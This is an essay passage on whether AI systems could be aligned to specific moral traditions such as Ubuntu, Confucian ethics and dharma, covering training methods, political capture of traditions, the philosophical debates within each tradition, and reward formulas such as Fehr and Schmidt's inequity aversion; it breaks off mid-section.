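# Culturally Specific Ethical Frameworks as Value Targets for AI Systems, and the Risk of Political Capture

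## Moral traditions as targets for AI behaviour

Value alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, but researchers often do not specify whose values they mean. Some researchers, communities and governments want AI systems to follow a particular moral tradition, such as Ubuntu (an ethic of community from sub-Saharan Africa), Confucian ethics, or the Hindu teaching on dharma (right conduct). Their proposals raise technical questions about how to describe a tradition to a machine and how to train the machine on that description. They also raise the political question of who decides what the tradition requires.

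The traditions disagree even on ordinary requests. Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave three commercial language models ten personal dilemmas in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* In one, a student asks what to do about a degree course that their parents chose and paid for with savings and loans. The student is failing, hates the course and wants to leave for work they have pursued seriously for years. The parents say leaving would devastate them and humiliate the family.

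A Confucian adviser would begin with what the student owes their parents. Metz (2020), in *Communication Strategies in the Light of Indigenous African and Chinese Values*, describes Confucian harmony as a relationship between people who remain different, very often in unequal roles. Those with more education and virtue direct the others for the benefit of both, and the others defer. Filial piety, the duty of children to defer to and support the parents who cared for them, ranked first among forty values in a survey of Chinese respondents that Metz cites. The student may still object, but gently and in private, so that the parents do not lose face. The parents, in turn, are supposed to use their authority for the child's good, so a student who is failing a course can raise that with them.

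An adviser working from the African ideas of harmony that Metz describes would call a meeting. Harmony here means sharing a way of life and caring for one another's quality of life. Family comes first and elders' views carry weight, but participation is even-handed by default, with more room for blunt speech. The aim is an agreement that everyone affected can accept, so neither a command from the parents nor the student walking out would settle the matter. Metz was writing about communication between Chinese and African people, so both answers stretch his account to cover a family quarrel. An individualist adviser would say the decision is the student's own. Jeripity Venkata found that the models favoured individualist answers more than surveys of the users' countries would predict, though the test was small and other language models scored the replies.

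Each of these answers expresses a different value target, the set of values that designers try to make a system's behaviour follow. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of value alignment were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates a system that follows a user's instructions from one that serves the user's interests and one that does what the user morally ought to do, by some individual's or society's standard. These systems would respond differently if the student asked for help with a letter of withdrawal. The first would write the letter, the second might first ask about money and grades, and the third would need a view on what children owe their parents.

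A specification method is any way of telling a system what to aim at, such as a reward function, constraints, written principles, examples or human feedback. Designers could pursue the same Confucian target through a page of rules or thousands of sample answers, and the results might differ considerably. Gabriel doubts the choice of method is neutral. He expects methods that maximise a numerical reward to suit moral theories that also maximise a quantity, such as utilitarianism, better than theories built on rights or constraints.

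A moral tradition is a body of ethical teaching, practice and argument, including internal disputes, that a community carries on over generations. For example, Varshney (2023), in *Decolonial AI Alignment*, points out that some Indian schools of thought reject the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures, and that B. R. Ambedkar, who campaigned for the rights of Dalits (groups below the traditional caste hierarchy), wrote critical readings of revered texts. Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, adds that cultures change through crises and contact with one another, which makes a description of a culture at any one time a poor guide.

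Fidelity is how closely a system's judgements and reasons match those that competent adherents of the tradition would accept. A model that advises the student to stay because the loans would otherwise go to waste may reach a conclusion that some Confucians share, but it does so by weighing costs rather than by Confucian reasoning. Since competent adherents disagree, a faithful system may need to reproduce a range of answers.

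### How a model acquires its behaviour

A large language model is a network of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. According to Varshney, pretraining uses trillions of tokens and takes months on thousands of high-end processors. Developers can filter the text, but they do not usually state a value target at this stage. The model still picks up values from the text. Jeripity Venkata suggests that English-language self-help books, relationship forums and therapy transcripts help explain the individualist advice.

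Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of requests paired with the answers developers want. If Confucian scholars wrote good replies to the student's question and to a few thousand like it, fine-tuning would make similar replies more likely, including for requests outside the set. Jacaranda Health, which builds a maternal health service in East Africa, took a similar approach with Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had released. According to Varshney, Jacaranda trained the model further on 322 million tokens of Kiswahili, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about health care and agriculture.

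Writing good answers is slow, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, judges compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer the judges would prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, r. In a common version, the predicted probability that judges prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), which is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's. The language model then produces new answers, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can also have an AI system judge the answers using a constitution, a written set of principles. In both cases, the people who pick the judges or write the principles decide whether the model appeals to autonomy or to filial piety when it advises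 a student.

An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour without retraining all of it. In the best-known kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to them. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it needs 65,536, about 0.4 per cent as many. Small organisations can afford to train an adapter, and developers can swap one for another because each stays separate from the base model. Varshney proposes a public library of adapters for different communities' values.

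### Popular opinion, moral teaching and state policy

Someone who asks for a "Chinese" or an "Indian" model may want it to reflect the average opinions of a population, the teaching of a tradition, or the policy of a state that claims the tradition. These are separate targets and need different evidence.

Opinion is the easiest target to measure. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) argues on practical grounds for aligning AI systems with cultural communities. A single global target hides systematic differences between populations, while fitting a system to each individual takes a lot of data and works badly for new users. Surveys can pick up patterns shared within a community without assuming that all its members agree. They also reach people whom scholars and priests may never have consulted.

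However, a survey records what people think, which is not always what their tradition teaches. *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset for training models on national values, uses answers from the Integrated Values Surveys as they stand. Where a respondent strongly approved of bribery, or of giving men more right to jobs than women, the dataset contains text defending that position. This is a faithful record of opinion, but a Confucian teacher would have no reason to accept a defence of bribery as Confucian just because many respondents gave it. Gabriel makes the general point that we cannot work out what people ought to do just from what they do or believe, since they may be mistaken. Survey answers can also fail to reflect values that a tradition does teach. Metz counts Japan among the societies that Confucian harmony has influenced, yet on the survey items that Jeripity Venkata selected, Japanese respondents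 came out as the most individualist of the ten countries. The student would probably get quite different advice from a model fitted to present-day Japanese opinion than from one trained on the sayings of Confucius.

To learn what a tradition teaches, designers have to consult its texts, stories, rituals and teachers, and then decide who has interpretive authority, the standing to say what the tradition requires in a given case. Recognised authorities know the material far better than a random sample of citizens does, but they can also preserve exclusions that many adherents now reject. Metz notes, for example, that Confucian hierarchy traditionally placed women below men.

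State policy is harder to separate from a tradition's teaching, because officials can present their rules in the tradition's vocabulary and because designers who want a system to work in a country have to reckon with both. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a benchmark of how safely language models answer children, includes a scoring guide for a Chinese setting that combines the two. The guide penalises answers that coach a child to defy or directly confront parents, citing filial piety. In the same list, it penalises answers that editorialise about Tibet, Taiwan or Tiananmen, or that encourage a child to test such topics at school or online. Both rules may protect a real child, but the first has roots in Confucian ethics and the second responds to current political conditions in China. Once developers have trained a model on the combined list, users cannot tell from its answers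 which of these explains a given piece of caution.

### The case for a specific target and the case against it

Varshney, a researcher at IBM, accuses the companies that build language models of moral absolutism. On his account, a powerful provider treats its own Western ethics as universally correct and marginalises other ways of thinking about right and wrong. He regards this as a continuation of colonial rule, which also set out to change what colonised peoples valued. The companies state values such as "helpfulness" and "harmlessness", which sound hard to oppose, but he asks whom the system is helping. In the student's case, it might be the student or the family that took on the debt.

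He supports the charge with details of how companies work. Firms that supply human judges require them to apply the client's values or lose their pay. The AI company Anthropic drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights when it wrote a constitution for its model Claude, and the communities where people would use the model had no chance to challenge the document. Companies that sell access to a model but keep its weights closed prevent others from retraining it properly. Finally, all the usual methods start from explicit instructions, whereas Hindu teachers have mostly conveyed morality through stories.

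Others share at least the diagnosis. *Culture in the Code* (2026) argues that alignment with "human" values often means alignment with "Western" values in practice. Bell and Metz, in *Confucianism and Ubuntu*, consider the aspirations and practices of Western societies alone an insufficient basis for a theory of universal moral reasoning. Their objection could support either a separate target for each tradition or a universal ethic that draws on more of them. Varshney's description of company practice dates from 2024, and part of his argument falls short because a written principle with general scope is not necessarily absolutist. Much depends on whether the people living under it can get it changed, and his complaint about closed models is strongest on this point.

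Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, follows John Rawls in arguing that even if someone discovered the true moral theory, evidence and reason alone would not persuade everyone, because reasonable people hold contrasting beliefs about value. Designing AI around a single doctrine would therefore impose it on people who do not accept it, and because the technology is powerful, this could "ultimately lead to forms of domination". He proposes that designers look for principles that people with different moralities can each endorse for their own reasons. He thinks human rights are a promising candidate, with justifications available in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

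The argument applies to a Confucian or dharmic system as much as to a utilitarian one. The student may live in a country with a long Confucian history and be a Christian, a Daoist or someone who gave up the family's beliefs years ago. Gabriel grants that aligning a system with the principles of justice its own society endorses has intuitive appeal, but he gives three reasons why this isn't enough. Oppressive practices sometimes have wide support, decent groups that each follow their own morality still come into conflict, and AI, like the internet, may be hard to divide along national lines.

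Critics of culturally specific targets also worry about relativism, the view that right and wrong hold only relative to a culture, which would leave nobody able to fault a practice that a culture accepts. Gabriel rejects what he calls a naive version of it. Varshney treats warnings about too much relativism as paternalistic and sees dismantling them as part of the decolonial project. That answers an outsider who lectures a community, but not a member who complains of mistreatment within it. The Hindu thought he describes offers a better reply. It recognises common duties, such as not harming living beings and telling the truth, alongside duties that vary with context, which shows that an ethic can be highly sensitive to context and still condemn some things everywhere.

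Younas tries to avoid choosing between imposing universal values and treating each culture's ethics as closed to outsiders. He finds that more than a hundred AI ethics frameworks from around the world share themes such as fairness, transparency and accountability, and takes this as a sign that cultures are already working out an ethics together. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a 2019 survey of 84 such documents by Jobin and colleagues, cited by Gabriel, found shared principles but substantive disagreement about what they meant and who was bound by them.

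Varshney quotes Gabriel's sentence about domination and asks what such domination could be if not colonialism. Both warn of domination, but Varshney is thinking of companies that impose values on communities, and Gabriel of anyone who imposes a doctrine on people who reject it. A regional model could free a community from a foreign company's values but leave some of its members with no alternative to the values of a ministry or a council of elders. The concern about domination therefore cannot settle whether a target should be universal or culturally specific, but it is a reason to examine who chose the target and whether the people living with the system can contest that choice or use something else.

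### Political capture and ordinary influence

Preachers, parties, reformers and teachers have always tried to change moral traditions, and a community that decides its own values will decide some of them through this kind of political contest. Political capture is the narrower case in which a group gains control over how a tradition is selected, interpreted or tested, so that an AI system serves the group's aims under the tradition's name.

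A test for political capture can be drawn from Gabriel and Varshney, though neither proposes one. Gabriel denies that governing a territory by itself gives anyone the right to determine how AI is used there. Varshney describes a tradition kept alive by internal argument. *Positive Alignment* (2026) comes close to combining these ideas when it calls on designers to preserve the conditions that any moral community needs to deliberate and evolve. The test is whether one group controls how the tradition is interpreted, and whether it shuts out adherents who dispute the dominant reading.

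A council of Confucian scholars might approve a strict model that tells the student to stay on the course. If the council publishes its reasons and the minority's objections, and rival scholars remain free to release their own model, it has only exercised influence, even if outsiders find the advice harsh. A ministry would capture the tradition if it appointed the only panel of interpreters, barred scholars who stress the child's duty to remonstrate, and graded the model against an answer key it wrote itself, even if its model gave the student the same advice as the council's. A progressive company would also capture the tradition if it removed deference to parents from a model, sold the model as Confucian and gave no Confucian a chance to object.

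A test for capture based on results would be simpler, but it would only restate critics' own values, because they could call any outcome they disliked capture. Results still matter because a community can deliberate openly and choose a target that seriously harms people. Gabriel therefore wants constraints on AI even where a harmful practice has broad support. A rights floor, a minimum of protections that no culturally specific value target may override, deals with that problem. Whether a system respects the floor does not show whether it has been captured.

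The language people use to defend a target doesn't help in judging it either. Varshney reports that Hindutva, the Hindu nationalist movement, has used decolonial arguments to justify anti-Muslim vigilantism and legislation, and he presents his own decolonial proposal as the antithesis of that movement.

The exclusion of dissent can be hard to recognise because traditions differ in how they expect people to disagree. According to Metz, a Confucian subordinate objects quietly and in private, while African practice favours open discussion. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether objections reach decision-makers and sometimes change their decisions. An inspector who counted only public protest would find capture in almost any Confucian institution. Private objections, however, are easy to ignore and difficult for an outsider to verify.

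The test is harder to apply when some adherents have never had access to a tradition's customary channels, as with Dalits in much of Hindu society. If existing custom is enough to pass, the test will allow arrangements that have silenced some adherents for centuries. Requiring that every adherent be able to object means taking a side, and a defender of a strongly hierarchical ethic can fairly complain that *Positive Alignment* does the same by recommending that designers anchor systems in values that do not preclude liberty and pluralism. Defining a tradition to include its own disputes already favours the dissenters, and authorities who deny that any legitimate dispute exists will not accept that definition.

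## What Ubuntu, Confucian and dharmic ethics require of an agent

Building a moral tradition into a machine requires knowing what makes an act right in that tradition, who owes what to whom, how people learn to judge, and what adherents still argue about. Writers on AI often skip these questions and treat non-Western traditions as a group. *Stimuli from selected non-Western approaches to AI ethics* (Ziesche, 2023) compares ten concepts with Western AI ethics, but covers Ubuntu and the Confucian values behind Chinese policy in a single comment, as "collectivism approaches". Ubuntu, Confucian ethics and dharma all emphasize relationships, but they differ on which relationships matter and why.

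### Ubuntu

Ubuntu, a word from the Nguni languages of southern Africa, means roughly "humanness". The idea is often expressed in the maxim that a person is a person through other persons. Desmond Tutu, the archbishop who led South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, explained that people use the word to praise someone generous, hospitable and compassionate.

The maxim does not resolve conflicts between values, and Thaddeus Metz set out to find a general principle that would. In his chapter in Ukpokolo's *Themes, Issues and Problems in African Philosophy* (2017), he seeks a principle that people in sub-Saharan Africa have good reason to believe, given moral judgements they already find less controversial. He does not present it as a description of what most Africans believe or claim that it is true.

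Metz tests candidates against twelve of these judgements. Six are about equally common among Africans and Westerners, such as that it is wrong to kill innocent people for money or to break a promise for a small gain. He thinks the other six are more widespread in sub-Saharan Africa. According to these, it is wrong, at least to some degree, to push a policy through against dissent, to make retribution the main aim of punishment, to create wealth mainly by competing, to distribute it by individual rights instead of need, to ignore other people and flout communal norms, and not to marry and have children. Metz describes these differences as tendencies, not essences. He illustrates one of them with a survey of nuns at a convent. After chores and prayers, the German sisters often went on knitting or sewing while the African sisters talked, and each group thought the other morally lacking.

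Most of the principles Metz finds in the literature fail to account for some of the twelve. If an action is right because it improves people's welfare, it is hard to explain why a secret theft is wrong when it leaves people better off overall. Adding individual rights explains why theft is wrong, but not why consensus matters when a majority vote would serve welfare more efficiently. Metz thinks the dominant reading is probably that people should realise their own humanity by relating well to others. He objects that someone who will die without a new kidney could relate well to others for many more years by killing a stranger for the organ, so the theory seems to permit murder. It also gives the wrong reason for helping people, which is that helping makes the helper a better person.

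Metz settles on harmony, which he divides into identity and solidarity. People share an identity when each thinks of themselves as part of a "we", the others include them in it, they have common ends, and they coordinate to reach them. Solidarity, or good-will, means wishing others well, believing they are worthy of help, helping them for their own sake, and feeling good or bad depending on how they fare. Managers and workers in a firm can share an identity without much solidarity. The party that enforced apartheid did too, which is why Metz thinks identity alone has little moral weight. As an example of solidarity without identity, he imagines two strangers in separate rooms who each press a button that benefits the other and never learn who helped them. He ranks solidarity alone above identity alone but below the two combined, which he compares to friendship or to love in a broad sense.

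In the 2017 chapter, an act is right insofar as it promotes shared identity grounded on good-will, and wrong insofar as it encourages division and ill-will. Metz already saw a difficulty with a rule to produce as much harmony as possible. If the student who is failing the course their parents chose hides the grades, and the lie keeps the family close for years, the rule could approve of the lie. Metz therefore wanted to add a ban on using division and ill-will as means. Metz (2025), in *Cross-cultural and Applied Ethics in the Light of a Relational Moral Theory*, describes a different principle, that right action respects people's capacity to take part in relationships of identity and solidarity. The lie would then wrong the parents because it excludes them from a decision they believe they are sharing. Respect can also permit hostile acts that prevent worse ones, such as a peacekeeper shooting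 attackers who are trying to kill a woman for her ethnicity. A designer who told a system to maximise harmony would therefore encode a version of the theory that Metz has moved away from.

Philosophers dispute whether the result is still Ubuntu. Edwin Etieyibo accuses Metz of cultural imperialism for leaving out parts of the African tradition that seem unpromising to an international audience of philosophers. Metz replies that no people has worked out everything about right and wrong, and points to African philosophers who apparently approved of dividing education and jobs by gender. Oyowe objects that Metz's account moves towards the liberal tradition. Metz defends his theory well as ethics, but the objections still matter if the aim is to build a system faithful to Ubuntu. A system that followed his principle would follow an ethic that one philosopher has selected and improved, and some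 competent adherents might not recognise it. Keeping all twelve judgements would also cause problems, because the system would tell childless users that they were neglecting a duty.

Yvonne Mokgoro, a judge on South Africa's Constitutional Court, doubted that anyone could codify African morality at all, and thought that people know it when they see it. If she is right, no written principle would be enough, and designers would have to work from cases and from people who can judge them.

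An older dispute is about what makes someone a person. In 1984 the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued that in African thought the community defines who is a person. He held that human beings become persons by fulfilling the obligations of their stations in life, and that some fail. His evidence included the English habit of calling a baby "it" and the practice in African communities of mourning a child with far less ceremony than an old person.

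In *Person and community in African thought*, the Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye (2002) rejects both Menkiti's evidence and his conclusion. He is surprised that anyone would draw conclusions about African thought from English grammar. Akan, a language of Ghana, uses the same pronoun for "he", "she" and any living "it", so by Menkiti's reasoning not even the oldest man would be a person. Akan mourners restrain themselves after a child's death because they believe that too much grief could make the mother infertile or keep the child from being reborn. The Akan do say that a cruel or selfish man "is not a person", but Gyekye takes this as a judgement on the man's conduct, which assumes that he is a person and could have done better. He thinks people can fail to achieve social status, not personhood, and that this status depends on such things as marrying, raising children and responding to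 the group's needs.

Gyekye calls his view moderate communitarianism. He holds that everyone is born into a community and needs one to flourish, but that the community only partly makes them who they are. They also have a rational will, which lets them assess communal values and revise or reject them. Gyekye derives individual rights from this capacity, but he ranks duties above rights and would let a community occasionally override some rights to protect its own good. He also thinks people have a duty to help someone in distress, even if that person has no right to the help. An adviser who followed Gyekye would take the student's plans seriously, since people also have duties to themselves, but would not begin with the student's right to choose.

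The two men may be closer than Gyekye suggests. In a passage he quotes, Menkiti links personhood to "ethical maturity", which sounds more like a moral achievement than a test of who counts as human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Akan Philosophy of the Person* describes a similar idea in Akan thought, citing the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu for the view that people achieve personhood by degrees. It also notes that Zambia's President Kaunda once praised Margaret Thatcher as "truly a person". Wiredu and Gyekye, both leading Ghanaian philosophers, therefore give different accounts of the Akan concept. *The Menkiti-Gyekye conversation* (2018) criticizes Menkiti for describing the African view in the terms of modern philosophy and adopting a dichotomy that came with them, and examines whether Gyekye avoided doing the same.

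Philosophers also disagree about whom the community's duties cover. In the most radical position described in *Community in African Moral-Political Philosophy* (Metz, 2024), only the clan that continues across generations ultimately matters. Others hold that individuals have dignity because they belong to a clan, belong to the human family, are capable of relating communally, or have in fact done so. Metz points out that basing dignity on clan membership leaves outsiders with no moral standing in a clan member's eyes. Basing it on having actually related well to others would protect outsiders but leaves the standing of infants unclear. A system that answers questions from strangers would need to take a position on this, and instructing it to follow "Ubuntu" would not settle which one.

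Menkiti holds that people learn to judge by growing older within a community. He cites an Igbo proverb that what an old man sees sitting down, a young man cannot see standing up. Gyekye agrees that communities instruct, advise and admonish their members, but insists that people already have the moral capacity themselves. Much judgement is also collective, and it takes time to reach an agreement that everyone can accept and to build the trust it depends on. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026), an Ubuntu-based account of trust in AI, stresses that trust grows out of long relationships and that developers cannot create it by complying with a checklist.

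### Confucian ethics

The *Analects* is a collection of sayings and conversations that followers of Confucius compiled after his death in 479 BCE. In it, a good act expresses ren, often translated as benevolence or humaneness, usually through li, or ritual propriety. Li covers funerals and sacrifices, but also how to greet a guest or speak to a superior. Confucius asks what a person without ren could have to do with ritual (3.3), and he tells his student Yan Hui that ren consists in mastering oneself and returning to li (12.1). Acting well therefore requires both kind feeling and the right form, though the *Analects* contains no single test of right action.

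In Confucian ethics, what people owe one another depends on their roles. Asked about government, Confucius answers that the ruler should be a ruler, the minister a minister, the father a father and the son a son (12.11). His follower Mencius, in the fourth century BCE, named five relationships and a standard for each: affection between father and son, rightness between ruler and minister, separate functions for husband and wife, order between old and young, and trust between friends. Metz's principle starts instead from a capacity that nearly everyone has. He leaves open whether and how far people should favour those closest to them, whereas a Confucian would normally start with those people.

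The duties also arise from the past relationship between the people involved. Zai Wo, a student of Confucius, thinks three years is too long to mourn a parent and proposes one (17.21). Confucius asks whether he would feel at ease eating fine rice and wearing brocade so soon. Zai Wo says he would, and Confucius tells him to go ahead. After Zai Wo leaves, Confucius says that Zai Wo lacks ren and points out that a child does not leave its parents' arms until it is three years old. The three years of mourning correspond to years of care that the child received and cannot return in any other way.

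Learning to judge takes most of a lifetime. Confucius says that he set his mind on learning at fifteen, but that only at seventy could he follow his heart's desires without overstepping the mark (2.4). He teaches largely through examples, including the conduct of legendary sage kings, and fits his advice to the person in front of him. When Zilu and Ran You separately ask whether to put what they hear into practice at once, he tells Zilu to consult his father and elder brothers first and tells Ran You to go ahead (11.22). He explains to a puzzled third student that Ran You hangs back and needs urging, while Zilu has energy enough for two and needs restraint. He also judges changes in ritual case by case, for reasons that could not be inferred from his rulings alone. He accepts the new fashion for silk ceremonial caps because they are more economical than linen, but refuses to adopt the new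 custom of bowing at the top of the steps because he finds it arrogant (9.3).

The hardest case for outsiders is *Analects* 13.18. The Duke of She boasts that one of his people is so upright that he testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that among the upright people where he comes from, fathers cover up for their sons and sons for their fathers, and that uprightness is found in this.

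Readers have argued about the case for more than two thousand years. Han Feizi, a critic of the Confucians in the third century BCE, told a version in which the chief minister had the son executed for betraying his father, and concluded that being an honest subject conflicts with being a dutiful son. The dispute became heated again in China in the early 2000s, when the philosopher Liu Qingping argued that Confucians put family feeling above justice and that this encourages corruption. He relied mainly on two stories that Mencius tells about the sage king Shun. In one, Mencius considers what Shun would do if his father committed murder. Shun would let the judge arrest his father, but would then give up the throne, secretly carry his father off and live happily with him by the sea. In the other, Shun grants a territory to a brother who had repeatedly tried to kill him.

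Guo Qiyong, who led the reply, argued that concern for other people grows from love within the family, so a state that makes children inform on their parents damages the source of the virtue it wants. Defenders also point out that many legal systems excuse close relatives from giving evidence. The Tang dynasty's code let relatives conceal most of one another's crimes, though not treason, and since 2012 China's criminal procedure law has prevented courts from forcing a defendant's spouse, parents or children to appear as witnesses. The philosopher Yong Huang reads the son's silence as a way of keeping his father's trust so that the son can persuade him to put things right. This fits Confucius's advice to remonstrate gently with one's parents (4.18).

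Declining to testify is much easier to defend than hiding a theft, and the comparison with modern law supports only the first. Huang's reading would also help the owner of the sheep, whom the passage never mentions, but Confucius does not say in 13.18 that the son should try to get the animal returned. Liu's charge is strongest against Shun's treatment of his brother, because Shun was a ruler using public office to benefit a relative, while the son in 13.18 has no office to abuse. A system that advised every user to shield relatives from the law would oversimplify Confucian ethics, because Confucians disagree about which crimes a child may conceal and how, and about what the child must do afterwards. Some put rightness first, including Xunzi, who wrote in the third century BCE that the highest conduct is to follow what is right and not one's father when the two conflict.

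### Dharma

Dharma is hard to reduce to a single principle. Varshney describes pre-colonial Indian thinkers as arguing over what dharma was, without seeking universal rules. He loosely compares the Mīmāṃsā school with Western theories of duty, Nyāya with those of consequences and Vaiśeṣika with those of virtue, but sees no Western equivalent for Yoga. Ziesche reports a simpler formula, in which an action is righteous when its motive, means and consequences are all righteous and in harmony. This formula is useful, but it leaves out who is acting, which is central to the distinction Varshney draws.

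Sādhāraṇa-dharma is the Sanskrit name for the common duties, including ahiṃsā (non-harm) and satya (truthfulness). Viśeṣa-dharma is particular to a person's station, skills, family, relationships and circumstances. It can adapt a common duty to a context, so a soldier may believe in ahiṃsā and still kill enemy soldiers on the battlefield, and a doctor committed to satya may lie to protect a patient from shock. Viśeṣa-dharma can also create duties unrelated to the common ones.

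What an agent may do then depends on how far a particular duty can excuse breaking a common one. If the duties of any station could override the common duties, the common duties would forbid nothing. Varshney offers examples but no procedure. On his account, people find the limit by comparing their situation with a story. Someone facing a dilemma between a father and a son looks for a similar father and son in the epics or the purāṇas (collections of lore), and can extend the comparison to a teacher and student or a monarch and subject.

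The Sanskrit epic *Mahābhārata* contains a story about this limit. An ascetic named Kauśika has vowed always to tell the truth. When robbers ask him which way some fugitives went, he tells them, the robbers kill the fugitives, and Kauśika eventually goes to hell. The god Krishna tells this story to the warrior Arjuna, who is about to kill his elder brother Yudhiṣṭhira to keep a vow. Earlier in the same war, Yudhiṣṭhira, who is famous for his honesty, had helped his side by misleading his old teacher. His chariot, which had always travelled slightly above the ground, then sank to the earth. The epic therefore doesn't support a simple rule that useful lies are permitted. A listener has to work out which story a new case resembles, and competent listeners may disagree.

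Varshney also claims that the Hindu ideal, unlike the feminist ethics of care, treats partiality to one's own children as selfish. This is hard to reconcile with the weight he gives to family in determining a person's duties. If he is right, though, dharma and Confucian ethics disagree about partiality to family, the issue in the stolen sheep case.

When duty depends on station, it matters how people get their station, which in India has often been by birth. In the *Bhagavad Gītā*, Krishna says that he created the four varṇas, or social classes, and that it is better to do one's own duty badly than someone else's well. B. R. Ambedkar, who was born into a Dalit family and later chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution, attacked this arrangement in *Annihilation of Caste* (1936), a speech whose hosts cancelled the event after reading the text. He argued that caste divides and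 ranks labourers as well as dividing labour, and that Hindus would not abandon it while they believed scripture made it sacred. He also complained that what Hindus called religion was a mass of rules, when it should have been a set of principles that people could apply responsibly.

Ambedkar also criticised the stories. In one episode of the *Rāmāyaṇa*, the hero Rama kills Śambūka, a man of the lowest varṇa, for practising religious austerities forbidden to his class. Ambedkar said that people who blame Rama misunderstand the situation, because Rama's particular duty as king was to uphold the four classes, which required him to punish anyone who crossed between them. A model that learned viśeṣa-dharma from the epics without the critical readings could also learn that such punishment is right.

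Ambedkar made the case from within India's moral debate. He quoted the scriptures closely and allowed that Hindus might find a basis for liberty, equality and fraternity in the Upanishads, the philosophical texts attached to the Vedas. In 1956 he left Hinduism for Buddhism, which is also an Indian tradition and has long rejected the authority of the Vedas. A designer who consulted only people who now call themselves Hindus would miss his views and those of the many Dalits who converted with him.

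Varshney faces a related objection. Critics say that nostalgic liberals' picture of "some pristine tolerant Hinduism" does a disservice to social justice, and he admits that his own description can look like such an idyll. The critics point to the oppression of Dalits and Adivasis (tribal peoples) and to patriarchal treatises such as the *Manusmṛti*, and some conclude that it would be best to ignore Hindu moral philosophy. In reply, Varshney cites the writer Siddhartha, who maintains that people can now separate caste and gender from Hinduism and rediscover it as a plural and liberating set of traditions. Varshney adds that some scholars regard the rigid caste system as a colonial construction, and that Hinduism is for him a lived practice, not nostalgia.

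The reply shows that a Hindu can consistently reject caste, but not that most Hindus have done so or that the texts teach context-specific duty without inherited rank. Ambedkar thought that separating the two required an open break with scriptural authority, and Varshney's plural Hinduism has room for schools that made such a break. Designers could reasonably encode this reformed version, but they should say that it is reformed. Otherwise they would be presenting part of a tradition as the whole, as political movements that speak for Hinduism or Ubuntu also do.

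### What an encoding has to preserve

Five features of a tradition can easily get lost when designers write it down as rewards, constraints or rules, or train a model on examples of it. The three traditions do not share all five to the same degree.

- Role-indexed duties are central to Confucian ethics and to viśeṣa-dharma, where the same act can be right for a son or a soldier and wrong for someone else. In African thought they appear in Menkiti's account of the obligations attached to a person's stations. They are much less prominent in Metz's principle, so an encoding of Ubuntu based on Metz alone would understate them.

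- Shared history matters most in Confucian ethics and Ubuntu. Confucian mourning answers to years of parental care, and an Ubuntu relationship gains trust and a common identity over time. Vows and family ties have a similar role in the Indian epics, although Varshney puts more weight on a person's station and present circumstances. A system that meets each user as a stranger lacks most of this information.

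- All three traditions rely on learned judgement, which they cultivate differently. Confucius adjusts his answer to the student's temperament, the African sources stress age, participation and long discussion, and a follower of dharma learns to see which story fits the case.

- Teaching by exemplar is strongest in the Confucian and dharmic traditions. Confucians hold up sage kings and the conduct of Confucius himself, while the epics often teach through heroes who get things wrong. Ubuntu has proverbs and the custom of praising someone as a true person, but its philosophers have put more effort into stating principles.

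- Live internal dispute is present in all three, over different questions. African philosophers disagree about whether the community makes someone a person, Confucians about how far family loyalty may obstruct justice, and heirs to the dharmic traditions about whether particular duties can survive without caste. A system that gave only Gyekye's answer, only Guo's or only Varshney's would be taking a side in an argument that adherents have not finished.

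## Writing relational duties as rewards, constraints and rules

A designer can write a duty into an AI system as a reward to maximise, a constraint on what the system may do, or a rule from which it works out what it ought to do. Each form suits some duties. Duties between particular people are harder to write because they can depend on who the people are to each other and on their history, and the simplest formulas include neither.

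### Rewards on outcomes

A reinforcement-learning agent learns to choose actions that bring a high total reward over time. The designer can base the reward on outcomes. For the student who wants to leave the degree course their parents paid for, a simple reward would be a weighted sum of the student's and the parents' future well-being. This handles trade-offs and uncertainty well. If leaving has a 70 per cent chance of making the student much happier and is certain to upset the parents, the system can compare the expected totals for leaving and staying.

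However, this reward does not reflect that these people are the student's parents. If the decision upset two strangers just as much, the total would be the same.

Economists ran into a related problem with models in which people care only about their own income. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that people also dislike inequality. They wrote the satisfaction of person i as

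U_i = x_i − (α_i / (n − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} max(x_j − x_i, 0) − (β_i / (n − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} max(x_i − x_j, 0)

Here x_i is what person i receives, x_j is what another person j receives, and n is the number of people. The first sum adds up how far others are ahead of i, and α_i is how much i minds being behind. The second adds up how far i is ahead of others, and β_i is how much i minds being ahead. Dividing by n − 1 turns the totals into averages. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β_i is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α_i, so people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

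Counting the parents as one person, suppose the student can either take 8 units of some benefit and leave them 4, or give each side 6. With β at 0.25, the unequal split is worth 8 − 0.25 × 4 = 7 to the student, who prefers it to the 6 from an equal split. With β at 0.6, the unequal split is worth 5.6, so the student prefers to split equally. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity Aversion Improves Cooperation in Intertemporal Social Dilemmas*, gave a version of the formula to learning agents in simulated games. In one game, apples grew only if some agents left the orchard to clean a river, and groups cooperated better when some members disliked being ahead.

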